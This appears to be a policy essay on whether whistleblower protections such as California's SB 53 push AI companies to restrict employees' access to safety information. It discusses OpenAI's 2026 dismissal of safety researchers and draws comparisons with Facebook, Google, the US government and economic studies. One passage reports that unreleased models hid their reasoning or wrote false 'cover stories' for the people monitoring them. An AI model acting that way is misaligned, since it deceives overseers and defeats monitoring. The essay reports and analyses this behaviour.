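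OpenAI gave few further details. It told the radio network NPR that each researcher had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It gave Forlini a similar answer, describing a pattern of misconduct without linking it to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

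Korbak's account contradicts this. He wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody explained what he had said, to whom or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation while it was going on, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them.

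Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning and notice when it plans something it shouldn't do. He says he cleared this work with his managers, discussed it with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from anything he shared. He wrote that in his exit call, OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies sharing any.

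Wang's dismissal concerned an executive's email account. She says she had permission to use it for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked again for her access to be removed.

The researchers also denied leaking to The Information, which published an article on September 1 about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised concerns about monitoring. They wrote that they had no reason to leak, because the article had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

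Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Companies often keep the details of a dismissal private, so OpenAI's refusal to give specifics is weak evidence against it. Wang's case makes it harder to believe that OpenAI simply fired people for talking to METR, because she says the company gave her a reason that was about an executive's email. But if Korbak describes the meeting accurately, OpenAI gave him a reason that it later left out of its public statements.

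None of the three describes a report to a government authority. Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone within their company, but not those who go to the press or a private organization. He knew of no law that would protect a disclosure to an outside safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He said the dismissals might still have been wrong and that he would wait for more facts. Nolan agreed that the researchers probably wouldn't legally qualify as whistleblowers.

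Bullock commented before the researchers had given their accounts. If Korbak was sharing only what his job required, he was using a channel that OpenAI had opened, not leaking or whistleblowing. The company decides what employees may share through such a channel, so they have little protection if managers later say they shared too much.

The dispute concerns an arrangement like the one Joshua Achiam described in 2024, in which employees could voice concerns publicly as long as they kept the company's secrets. OpenAI says the researchers failed to keep its secrets. The researchers say they did keep them, and that the company changed what counted as secret without telling anyone.

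### What the dismissals changed

The researchers worried that their former colleagues would become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts, because nobody could tell what was still allowed. Wang wrote that anyone who did either "could be next, without being told why". They also worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. On September 12, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

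OpenAI answered that it remained committed to outside evaluators. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Unlike a restriction on access, a chilling effect would lower the chance that each informed employee speaks, but would not directly change the number of informed employees. A company could even respond by sharing more. In the access model, when warnings are costly, a fear that halves each employee's chance of speaking can lead the company to inform twice as many people, which leaves the authority no more likely to hear of the danger.

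A company that may lawfully fire employees for talking to an outside group therefore has less need to restrict what they know. If a new law protected such conversations, restriction would become more attractive. This is a reason to take seriously the claim that warning rights lead companies to restrict information, but the October dismissals don't test it, because no law appears to protect the sharing that OpenAI was dealing with.

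The later changes at OpenAI that journalists have reported concern security. According to a November 24 Financial Times report summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and parts of its offices are now behind turnstiles or in "tented spaces". It keeps visitor meeting rooms separate from private ones and sets different access rules for each. On November 2, OpenAI also announced its next "security sprint", in which researchers from the company Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its defences. This brings in more outsiders, but to test computer systems rather than to review safety results.

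None of these reports says that OpenAI has cut its safety staff's access to test results since October or withdrawn METR's access. Such a change would be hard for outsiders to see so soon. A researcher who is no longer invited to a meeting may not know that it took place.

### Employees who still speak out

Despite restrictions and fear, AI employees spoke out in 2026. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a way to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The signatories included 394 people from OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues.

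In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about where the technology was heading. NPR reported that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision, although it had happened at a rival company. That month Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He took little risk in posting this, because he was quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive.

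Such statements show that many employees feel free to express alarm, but not how much those employees know. Anyone who reads the news could sign a letter about the pace of AI, and the signatories revealed no secrets by signing. Achiam's arrangement always allowed this kind of speech. Coxon spoke after he had decided to leave, so his example is weak evidence of what current employees feel they can say.

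The November 24 Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is better evidence about access. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the most powerful unreleased models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning completely or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release the models safely, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

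A strict tent would confine this sort of information to a few people. Yet it reached a journalist less than eight weeks after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, so neither tenting nor fear had closed off every source. But some of the people who spoke to Mills worked outside the companies, and she doesn't say how many of her sources had seen the test results themselves. Nobody can count the employees who would have talked to her a year earlier but now kept quiet.

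These sources spoke anonymously to the press, where American law offers them little protection. This looks more like leaking than a protected disclosure, so the warning rights in SB 53 probably didn't prompt their warning. If Anthropic or OpenAI tightens access in response, warning rights won't be the cause.

Employees' knowledge may soon matter more, because people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Mills.

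### Anthropic and Meta

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta restrict access. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. In 2025 it also set up a national security advisory council, whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

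Both sets of rules fit the espionage explanation. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and that foreign states or competitors might pressure its employees. Companies are legally required to tell investors about serious risks, so this concern is more than a pretext. Meta's rule keeps out executives from the rest of the company, whom it seems unlikely to fear as whistleblowers about AI safety. Meta may simply want to keep valuable research within one team.

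Even so, a system designed to catch spies could also expose a whistleblower before she has reported anything. An employee who collects test reports for the attorney general may open unfamiliar files and copy documents late at night, as a spy might. If she realizes that this could draw the company's attention, she might leave the documents alone, and the attorney general would get a vaguer report or none. These effects are inferred from how such monitoring usually works, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic has used its system against a whistleblower.

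Anthropic and Meta both now have strict rules, although in January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed SB 53's computing threshold. This is weak evidence that SB 53 isn't the main reason for restrictions, because if it were, Anthropic and Meta should have been slower to adopt them. But they may have crossed the threshold since January, or expected to, and it is unclear from the reports when Meta closed its building or when Anthropic began its monitoring. The comparison also covers only three companies, leaving out Google DeepMind and xAI.

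There is some evidence that AI companies are moving toward more openness. In September 2026, about eight months after SB 53's warning rights took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators see more of their work. A company that mainly wanted to keep the state from learning about dangers would be unlikely to invite in an outside evaluator such as METR. However, the promises came after a public scandal, and a company can choose what it shows evaluators.

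### Why the dates are not enough

The table sets the main events at OpenAI beside the development of warning rights for AI employees.

| Date | Warning rights | Access and security at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | | OpenAI fires Aschenbrenner and Izmailov |
| June 2024 | Employees publish the Right to Warn letter | |
| During 2024 | | OpenAI strengthens security and puts o1 in a tent |
| Early 2025 | | OpenAI speeds up the changes after DeepSeek's release |
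| May 2025 | Senators introduce the federal bill | |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | |
| January 2026 | SB 53's warning rights take effect | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI moves a quarter of its production engineers to security |
| October 2026 | | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, and prosecutors charge an engineer over a hidden recorder |

SB 53 can't have caused the first tents, because OpenAI put o1 in a tent at least a year before the law's warning rights began. California's general whistleblower law is older than OpenAI, so it can't easily explain why the company changed its rules in 2024. The August 2026 security drive came seven months after SB 53's rights took effect, but only about a month after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in.

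A company can also restrict access before a law on warning rights exists. By June 2024, when the open letter on a "right to warn" was published, OpenAI's managers knew that some of their employees wanted a right to go public with confidential information, and they could guess that legislators might take an interest. The reports don't give the month in which OpenAI limited information about o1 to approved employees, so it could have been before or after the letter. Even an exact date wouldn't show why OpenAI did it, because US officials were warning about Chinese espionage in the same year, and that could also have been the reason.

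Protected disclosures are hard to date as well, because SB 53 keeps employees' reports to the attorney general out of public records. In the week that news of the October dismissals broke, the attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. An employee's report may have contributed to that decision, or the attorney general may have acted on the news alone. If an employee did make a report and OpenAI knew of it, the company could have restricted access in response without outsiders seeing the connection.

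The public evidence does not show that warning rights caused any of these restrictions. Espionage and competition are enough to explain the tents, the vetting and the closed buildings. The dismissals in 2024 and the three in 2026 concerned alleged mishandling of information, though Aschenbrenner, who was dismissed in 2024, says an internal warning was also a major reason for his. OpenAI's restriction of "sensitive work" is the least certain case because neither its date nor its contents are public.

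Warning rights could still have made a small difference to any of these decisions, since a manager who limits access to a project to guard against spies may also leave out a few people who seem likely to call the attorney general. The kind of information a company restricts would be better evidence of its reasons than the timing. A spy would want the code that trains a model far more than a one-page statement that the model failed a safety test. If a company let hundreds of engineers read the code but hid the statement from most of its safety staff, fear of espionage would not explain the restriction well.

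## Organizations that restricted access after disclosures

Outsiders know that OpenAI narrowed access but mostly have to guess why. The reasons are better documented for Facebook, Google and the US government. In each case, after secret material became public, the organization restricted access to something that many of its people had been able to read, and someone in charge explained why.

This section includes only organizations that restricted access after a disclosure, so it can't show how often that happens. If 95 out of 100 organizations changed nothing after a major disclosure, someone looking for restrictions would find the other five and might think restriction was normal. The cases are more useful for showing what organizations restrict access to and whether warnings still get out.

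| | Facebook | Google | State Department | National Security Agency (NSA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What came out | Research on harm to users, 2021 | A secret search engine for China, 2018 | About 250,000 diplomatic cables, 2010 | Surveillance programs, 2013 |
| Legal protection | For reports to the authorities, but probably not for copies given to the press | None for the leak, though labor law covers some employee protest | None | None for the release to journalists |
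| Who lost access | Most staff outside the safety division | Staff who opened restricted files without a work reason | Users of a shared military network | Most system administrators, under the agency's plan |
| How soon | About a month | About a year | Within days of publication | Plan announced after two months |
| Reason given | Leaks, and the company's size | Data security | Protecting the cables | Limiting who could reach secret data |
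| Later disclosures | Reports to Congress and regulators | More leaks | More leaks | More leaks |

### Facebook's safety discussions

Frances Haugen was a product manager in Facebook's Integrity division, which tries to make the social network safer. She left in 2021 with thousands of internal documents, including research on how Instagram could harm young people. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them in September. According to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*, she also shared some of the documents with Congress and the SEC, and asked the SEC for whistleblower protection. American law protects reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, but probably didn't protect her for giving the same documents to a newspaper.

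Employees across the company had been able to read many of the division's discussions on Workplace, Facebook's internal social network. On October 12, a week after Haugen testified to the Senate, the company told staff that it would restrict who could view groups on subjects such as platform safety and election integrity. The engineering director who announced the change blamed an increase in "Integrity-related leaks", The Independent reported. Facebook also blamed leaks in its public statement, saying they hurt morale and could put employees who worked on sensitive subjects at risk.

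*Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021) described the new system, which the company introduced the same month it renamed itself Meta. The "Integrity Umbrella" was a list of the division's staff, just over 6,000 people, plus some from related departments. Anyone on it could join the division's private groups automatically. The rest of the company's 68,000 employees had to fill in a form and give a specific reason.

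Several employees pointed out that the Umbrella wouldn't have stopped Haugen, since she worked in the division when she collected the documents. Most of the employees who knew the research also kept their access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 6,000 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a warning, and each of the other 62,000, who rarely read the research, had a 1 in a million chance. Closing the groups to the 62,000 would remove 91% of the possible readers but only about 9% of the expected warnings.

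The change may have done more damage to the safety work itself. A senior engineer who had worked inside and outside the division wrote that the rest of the company already understood little about the division's problems, and that isolating the discussions would make this worse. Another predicted more leaks from disillusioned employees who had only partial information. Matt Perault, a former policy director at Facebook, called the policy "totally prudent" but expected it to lead to worse decisions.

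Senior managers also slowed research before it reached the private groups. Nick Clegg, who headed policy and communications, and other leaders asked for another review of reports before researchers shared them, even in those groups. Ten of the 70 talks already approved for an internal research summit got a second, stricter review. The company pulled two talks, including one on how to cope as a researcher when your employer constantly gets bad press. These steps may have weakened warnings more than the Umbrella did, because they limited what the 6,000 could learn from each other.

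IT World Canada's *Facebook Makes Some Message Boards Private To Stop Leaks* reports that Facebook said it had been working on the change for months. Andrew Bosworth, the incoming chief technology officer, told employees that it was not a response to a specific leak. He argued that people in a company this large gained little by stumbling on each other's work. But he wrote that "we also have lost some of the good faith that once bound us", and that good faith sounds much like the trust Joshua Achiam described at OpenAI. Heath thinks that the company had outgrown its openness and that the scandals sped up the change, which fits both the official announcement and Bosworth's memo.

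Nothing in these accounts shows that Facebook closed the groups specifically because of Haugen's protected reports. The company complained about leaks and misleading publicity, and it would probably have closed the groups even if she had gone only to the Journal. If she had gone only to the SEC, which handles such reports in confidence, managers might not have known about her disclosure. This suggests that AI companies are more likely to restrict access after a newspaper story than after a confidential report to an attorney general. But closing groups keeps information from employees who might report to the SEC as well as from those who might leak it.

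### Research on children in virtual reality

In October 2021, Mark Zuckerberg promised that his company would keep studying its effects on people "because it's the right thing to do". Six weeks later, company lawyers gave a slide presentation to researchers in Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division. The Washington Post's *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025) describes a copy of the slides. The lawyers warned about "sensitive" topics, including children and harassment, and suggested conducting the most sensitive studies under attorney-client privilege, which can shield communications with lawyers from an opponent in court. For this purpose, they advised researchers to copy lawyers on their emails, have lawyers review all findings, and share the findings only with people who needed to know.

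Jason Sattizahn, who studied user safety at Meta for six years, told the Senate that researchers in sensitive areas had to get a lawyer's approval at every stage, and that Meta isolated risky research so that the people doing it could not share what they knew (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). In written answers after the hearing, he added that lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures and told him which colleagues could receive them (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025).

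Cayce Savage, who led research on young users of virtual reality, gave a similar account. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), she recalls that research managers and her assigned lawyer told her the new process would "protect" researchers if their work leaked. The lawyers also said it would reduce the risk to Meta. Her account links the restrictions to leaks more directly than the slides do.

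The most serious allegation concerns an interview in Germany in April 2023. A teenager told Meta's researchers that adults had repeatedly propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn and a second researcher say their boss ordered them to delete the recording and notes. Meta neither confirmed nor denied this to the Post, but said any such deletion would have been made to comply with privacy laws on data about children under 13. Sattizahn and Savage answer that the mother had consented, and that the laws did not apply because nobody had interviewed the younger boy or recorded information that identified him.

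Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever rejected the wider accusation as a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". The company says that lawyers advise researchers but never approve or reject studies or edit results, and that the changes after Haugen were meant to make research more accurate. Lever also said that Meta had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies on social issues since early 2022, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

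Savage replied that approving a study is not the same as doing it. Meta had approved her project on establishing users' real ages and then cancelled it. The company says it did so because it was already developing other age checks and parental controls. Sattizahn said that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. The figure shows that Meta kept doing safety research, but it doesn't show who could read the results.

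The slides are the best evidence about access because they are Meta's own document, and the company defends the advice in them as ordinary legal practice. The claims that lawyers vetoed and rewrote research depend more on the researchers' word. But the slides don't prove that Meta was trying to prevent warnings. Privilege mainly protects a company from opponents who demand its documents in court, so lawyers might have given the same advice after a lawsuit with no whistleblower involved.

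Some of the alleged restrictions affected what Meta found out in the first place. A January 2023 legal memo told researchers that they might need to reword questions likely to bring up safety problems. Sattizahn says one of his studies found that virtual reality caused some users emotional harm, and a lawyer then made him remove the questions about that harm from later surveys. This is close to what Lin Nan's model of early-warning systems predicts.

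Sattizahn also says that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could deny knowing about them. If an AI company in California did the same, the evidence would be with people whom SB 53 mostly does not cover.

The controls applied to researchers but not to a product operations team, which helped a youth researcher search public app reviews and Facebook groups for complaints. Together they found hundreds of allegations of grooming, bullying and simulated sexual acts, and put them in a 59-page document for a small group of colleagues. They could find these complaints because customers were already using the headsets. An AI model kept for internal use would have no public customer complaints to search.

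### The warnings that followed

In May 2025 six current and former Meta employees, including Sattizahn and Savage, made a joint disclosure to Congress. Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them, says they also filed it with the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission. They supplied thousands of pages of documents, so three and a half years of tighter rules had not stopped well-informed employees from giving authorities detailed evidence. According to *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases* (Hughes, 2026), former employees and the documents that whistleblowers took were crucial to state attorneys general's cases against Meta.

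However, the report about the German interview didn't reach Congress until two years after the interview took place, when Savage had already resigned and Meta had fired Sattizahn. With wider access, somebody else might have given a warning earlier, but there is no way to know.

Two of the six were still working at Meta and had stayed anonymous. In July 2026 Grassley (2026) published a letter in which lawyers for Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge allege that Meta identified the two men and dismissed them that year. According to the letter, Meta told DeFriez that it had eliminated his job in a reorganization. The lawyers think Meta identified the men from their declarations to Congress, which described their jobs and the concerns they had raised. The Post had also quoted a message that someone at Meta had sent to DeFriez personally. The lawyers add that Meta records which employee opens which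 file and puts individual watermarks on some documents.

These are one side's allegations in a dispute over dismissals. They still illustrate the problem with anonymous reports, because the details that made the declarations convincing also helped identify who wrote them. A company that identifies a whistleblower this way has no reason to admit it, so the employee may struggle to prove retaliation. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta is relying on a similar evidence gap in another case, arguing that the plaintiff has not shown that the managers responsible knew of his protected activity.

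Meta has also punished leaks unrelated to reports to an authority. In 2025 it fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and said its ban applied "no matter the intent", according to TechRadar's *Meta says it has fired several employees for leaking internal data*. Many of these leaks were about meetings and product plans.

### Google's need-to-know rules

Google tightened its rules in 2019 after a long run of employee protests and press leaks. In August 2018 the Intercept, a news site, revealed Dragonfly, a project to build a censored search engine for China. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who had worked on the project, later said managers had kept security and privacy staff out of important meetings. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness about what they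 were building.

In this case, secrecy came before the protest and was one of the things employees were protesting about. It also failed to prevent the leak. An account that began with the 2019 rules would show protest leading to restriction but miss the earlier restriction that had helped cause the protest.

Under Google's new rules, employees could lose their jobs for opening documents marked "need to know" without authorization. In November 2019 Google fired four employees who had been active in protests, accusing them of systematically searching for colleagues' files and sharing what they found. The four said that Google had rewritten its policies to catch organizers. That month Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, also replaced the weekly all-staff meeting with a monthly one focused on business. He cited a coordinated effort to leak the meetings and a drop in the number of people watching.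 Andrew Bosworth gave a similar mix of reasons at Facebook two years later.

The firing of the four Google employees fell under the law that protects employees who act together over their working conditions. It did not test whistleblower law, because they had not been fired for reporting a danger to an authority. In December 2020 federal labor officials accused Google of illegally firing two activists, including one of the four.

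The case is relevant despite its age because Google is now one of the main AI companies. A rule against opening files can reduce the number of employees who know what is in them, even if the files remain technically accessible. An engineer who suspects that a model has failed a safety test may need to open the results to be sure, and could lose her job for doing so before she has anything to report. But the rule did not stop leaks at Google. In 2022 the Intercept published internal training material about Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government.

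### The US government after September 11, Manning and Snowden

The US government has alternated between sharing too little information and sharing too much. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, found in its 2004 report that excessive compartmentalization had kept agencies from combining what they knew. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, to a meeting in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa, but it did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001. Late that month an FBI agent investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole asked to join the search for him. An FBI analyst refused because she believed that rules separating intelligence from criminal cases forbade it.

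The Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules and that the agent could have joined the search. The actual rules were therefore less restrictive than the ones people followed. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company with strict tents might think she isn't allowed to tell the head of safety about a test result, even though the law protects her if she does.

The 9/11 Commission also criticized the need-to-know principle because it assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Officials could be punished for sharing too much and gained little by sharing. The FBI and CIA wanted to find the hijackers, and the case did not involve whistleblowers or any attempt to hide the danger from an authority. The finding is strong evidence that compartmentalization can stop an organization from recognizing a threat, but it cannot show how a company would respond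 if its employees had warning rights.

After the September 11 attacks, US agencies shared more information with each other. The State Department let users of SIPRNet, a military network for secret information, search a large database of its cables. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in November 2010. Within days, the department removed access to the database through SIPRNet, though people with access to a more secret network could still use it. The authorities had arrested Manning six months earlier, so the restriction, as at Facebook, came closer to publication than to the first sign of a problem.

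The Defense Department also stopped most SIPRNet computers from copying files to removable media. Analysts can still read everything they could read before and report it, whereas the State Department's measure removed their access to the cables.

In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required agencies with classified networks to set up programs to detect insider threats. It also barred these programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But the same file searches can set off an alert whether an employee is preparing a leak or a protected warning, so the exception depends on how investigators respond to the alert.

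In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of documents about the agency's surveillance. He had worked as a system administrator, a job that can give one person access to files from many separate projects. Two months after the first articles, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a plan to replace about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators with automated systems. The agency said the effort had begun before Snowden's disclosures and that they had sped it up. But in 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access, so the announcement overstates how much the agency restricted access.

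Manning and Snowden both released enormous amounts of material outside any channel the law protects. Snowden's disclosures were unprotected even though a federal appeals court later ruled that one of the programs he exposed, the bulk collection of phone records, was illegal. An AI company afraid of losing its model weights might learn from the government's reaction to these leaks, but that reaction is poor evidence of how a company would respond to a three-page report to California's attorney general.

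Government employees still made protected reports after these changes. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained to an inspector general about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. He had not heard the call, but officials who knew about it had told him in the course of ordinary work. They also said that White House lawyers had ordered the transcript moved to a system for especially sensitive secrets. The inspector general found the complaint credible, while Trump's defenders dismissed it as hearsay. The White House then released a record of the call, which confirmed much of what the officer had reported. He had been able to complain only because people with access to the information shared it with a colleague who lacked access, which the developers of OpenAI's o1 reportedly could not do.

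## Measured effects of whistleblower laws on companies

Economists and accounting researchers have compared companies affected by a new whistleblower law or reward with companies that were not. These studies cover hundreds or thousands of companies, including some that did not restrict access to information, whereas the cases of Facebook, Google and the US government cover only organizations that did. None of the studies is about AI, and most measure fraud or injuries rather than access to information within companies.

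### Accounting fraud after Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's current whistleblower program, which protects informants from retaliation and pays them 10% to 30% of the money collected when a tip leads to sanctions above $1 million. The program covered all public US companies at about the same time, so researchers had no obvious comparison group.

In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee compared companies that already faced whistleblowers who could hope for a reward with companies for which this risk was new. A company was in the first group if a state pension fund owned its shares and that state had a law rewarding people for reporting fraud against the state, including financial fraud. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had such laws.

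The F-score estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is that managers have manipulated them. After Dodd-Frank, this estimated probability fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. The estimates depend somewhat on the method. For the earlier state laws, Lee's 2017 dissertation found a fall of 7%, while the later joint study found 11.5%. In *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, Wiedman and Zhu (2023) also found that financial reporting fraud by US companies became significantly less likely, after allowing for economic trends and other parts of Dodd-Frank.

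Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, studied the effects of whistleblowing itself rather than of a whistleblower law. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, he used 317 public companies whose employees had complained of retaliation between 2003 and 2010. Compared with control firms, these companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years afterwards. But they had been unusually likely to misreport beforehand, so some might have improved anyway. Wilde also couldn't include whistleblowers who never filed a retaliation complaint.

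### Less wrongdoing or better concealment

A fall in detected fraud can mean that fewer companies commit fraud or that companies hide it better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 companies commit fraud and the authorities catch half of them, or ten. After a whistleblower law passes, they catch eight. There may now be only 16 companies committing fraud, with the authorities still catching half. Or there may still be 20, but they hide it from more of their employees and the authorities catch only 40%. If the authorities caught only 25%, eight cases would mean that 32 companies were committing fraud.

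The F-score avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone catching the fraud. But it is calculated from accounts that the company's own managers prepare, so it would also fall if managers learned to make false accounts look ordinary.

Other measures can separate the two explanations better:

| What researchers count | If wrongdoing fell | If companies hid more from employees |
|---|---|---|
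| Cases that authorities detect | Fall | Fall |
| Tips from employees | Fall | Fall |
| Deaths and other harm that outsiders record | Fall | Stay the same or rise |
| Violations found in random inspections that need no help from staff | Fall | Stay about the same |
| Employees who can see the relevant facts | No reason to fall | Fall |

US employers can normally dismiss a worker for any reason. In 1970, only California's courts recognized an exception for dismissals that violate public policy, but by 1990 courts in 42 states did. The exception came to protect workers who blew the whistle or claimed compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared states as they adopted the exception at different times and found that it reduced workplace injury and illness rates by 11% to 13%.

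Deaths are much harder for employers to hide than injuries such as a sprained back, which they can pressure workers not to record. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the spread of the exception explains about 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. They also found that employers complied better with safety rules. This is good evidence that protection can make workplaces safer, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from whistleblowing, because the cost of compensation claims also gives employers a reason to prevent injuries.

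Whistleblower statutes passed by state legislatures had less consistent effects. They seemed to reduce injuries, but the estimate depended on how the researchers calculated it. Statutes worked better where employers faced heavier penalties. Under the court-made exception, a dismissed worker could win punitive damages. SB 53's remedies are mainly lawyers' fees and court orders, so it may give companies a weaker reason to fix dangers.

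The bigger difference is that an AI company can keep a bad test result from most of its staff, while a factory can't hide a missing machine guard from the people who work there. The factory therefore has to fix the machine or risk a complaint.

### Do warnings increase?

Researchers can also count warnings directly. The False Claims Act, a federal law from the Civil War, lets private people sue companies that have defrauded the government and keep up to 30% of what the government recovers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined 5,138 of these lawsuits, filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals court decisions had raised the likely reward only in some parts of the country.

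Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case there, and more cases ended in a settlement, so the extra lawsuits don't seem to have been mostly baseless. Whistleblowers also did not become less likely to complain inside the company first. The study's main weakness is that it covers only complaints that reached a court, and about 2,500 further lawsuits from those years were still under seal.

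Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied sharp increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial harm of being fired in retaliation. They found that after these increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations. The effect was concentrated at companies where retaliation was more likely. However, benefits are only a stand-in for legal protection, and they may change how employees behave in other ways.

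Employees also have to know that they can report. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues a press release when a penalty exceeds a cutoff. In *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) studied 554 of these releases from 2003 to 2023. They compared workplaces near the penalized one and in the same industry with workplaces in other counties of the same state, where a penalty had fallen below the cutoff. After a release, tips from the nearby workplaces rose by about 15%, inspections and detected violations also rose, and injuries later fell.

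Only press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower program had a clear effect on tips, and that effect disappeared after about six months. News coverage also mattered. Injuries fell, but this is harder to interpret because a press release may frighten employers into improving safety even if nobody sends a tip.

All three counts of warnings already include the effect of whatever companies did in response. Complaints still rose, so any restrictions on information seem not to have fully cancelled the gain in these cases.

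But the companies may have had little chance to restrict internal information. More than half of the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied concerned the Department of Health and Human Services, and a clinic cannot easily hide its bills from the employees who prepare them. Six months may also be too short for a company to change which employees have access to which information.

### Moving accountants out of reach

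*Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor* (Lin, Song and Wang, 2025) came closest to measuring restricted access. It covered 2,615 companies headquartered outside the United States with operations inside it, from 2005 to 2015. Of these, 965 had registered with the SEC and so came under its whistleblower program, and 1,650 had not.

Accountants are well placed to notice false accounts, and the SEC can compel testimony much more easily from people in the United States than from people abroad. Lin and colleagues used online employment profiles to estimate the share of each company's accountants who were in the United States. After the program began, that share fell by 1.6 percentage points more at the registered companies than at the others, which is 7% of the average share of 22.8%.

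The companies' US sales didn't change significantly, and neither did the share of their other employees who worked in the United States. The shift was larger at companies that did more business in corrupt countries or earned more of their revenue in the United States. It was also larger where the SEC had no information-sharing agreement with regulators in the countries where a company was based and operated. This pattern fits an attempt to avoid warnings better than it fits ordinary cost cutting.

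The registered companies mostly hired fewer new accountants in the United States, and their senior accountants there became less likely to leave. Lin and colleagues suggest that managers wanted to keep people who already knew sensitive information, since a dismissed accountant has little reason to stay loyal. An AI company with the same worry might keep its experienced safety staff informed and tell new employees less.

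The registered companies' accounts showed more signs of manipulation after the program began, but their productivity did not clearly fall, so moving accountants seems to have done them little harm. The SEC also investigated these companies less often, in 0.96% of company-years compared with 2.05% before. More signs of manipulation and fewer investigations are what one would expect if the companies had become better at concealment. But the fall in investigations has no comparison group, because the SEC does not oversee the unregistered companies.

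The study's main weakness is that it measures where accountants work rather than which records they can see. An accountant in Paris may have access to the same records as one in New York and can also send the SEC a tip. The study's category of accountants also includes payroll and billing clerks, who may know nothing about a fraud. The registered companies were also much larger, averaging about 26 accountants in the United States, compared with two at the other companies. The researchers gave some companies more weight to make the groups comparable, but the groups could still differ in ways the data doesn't show.

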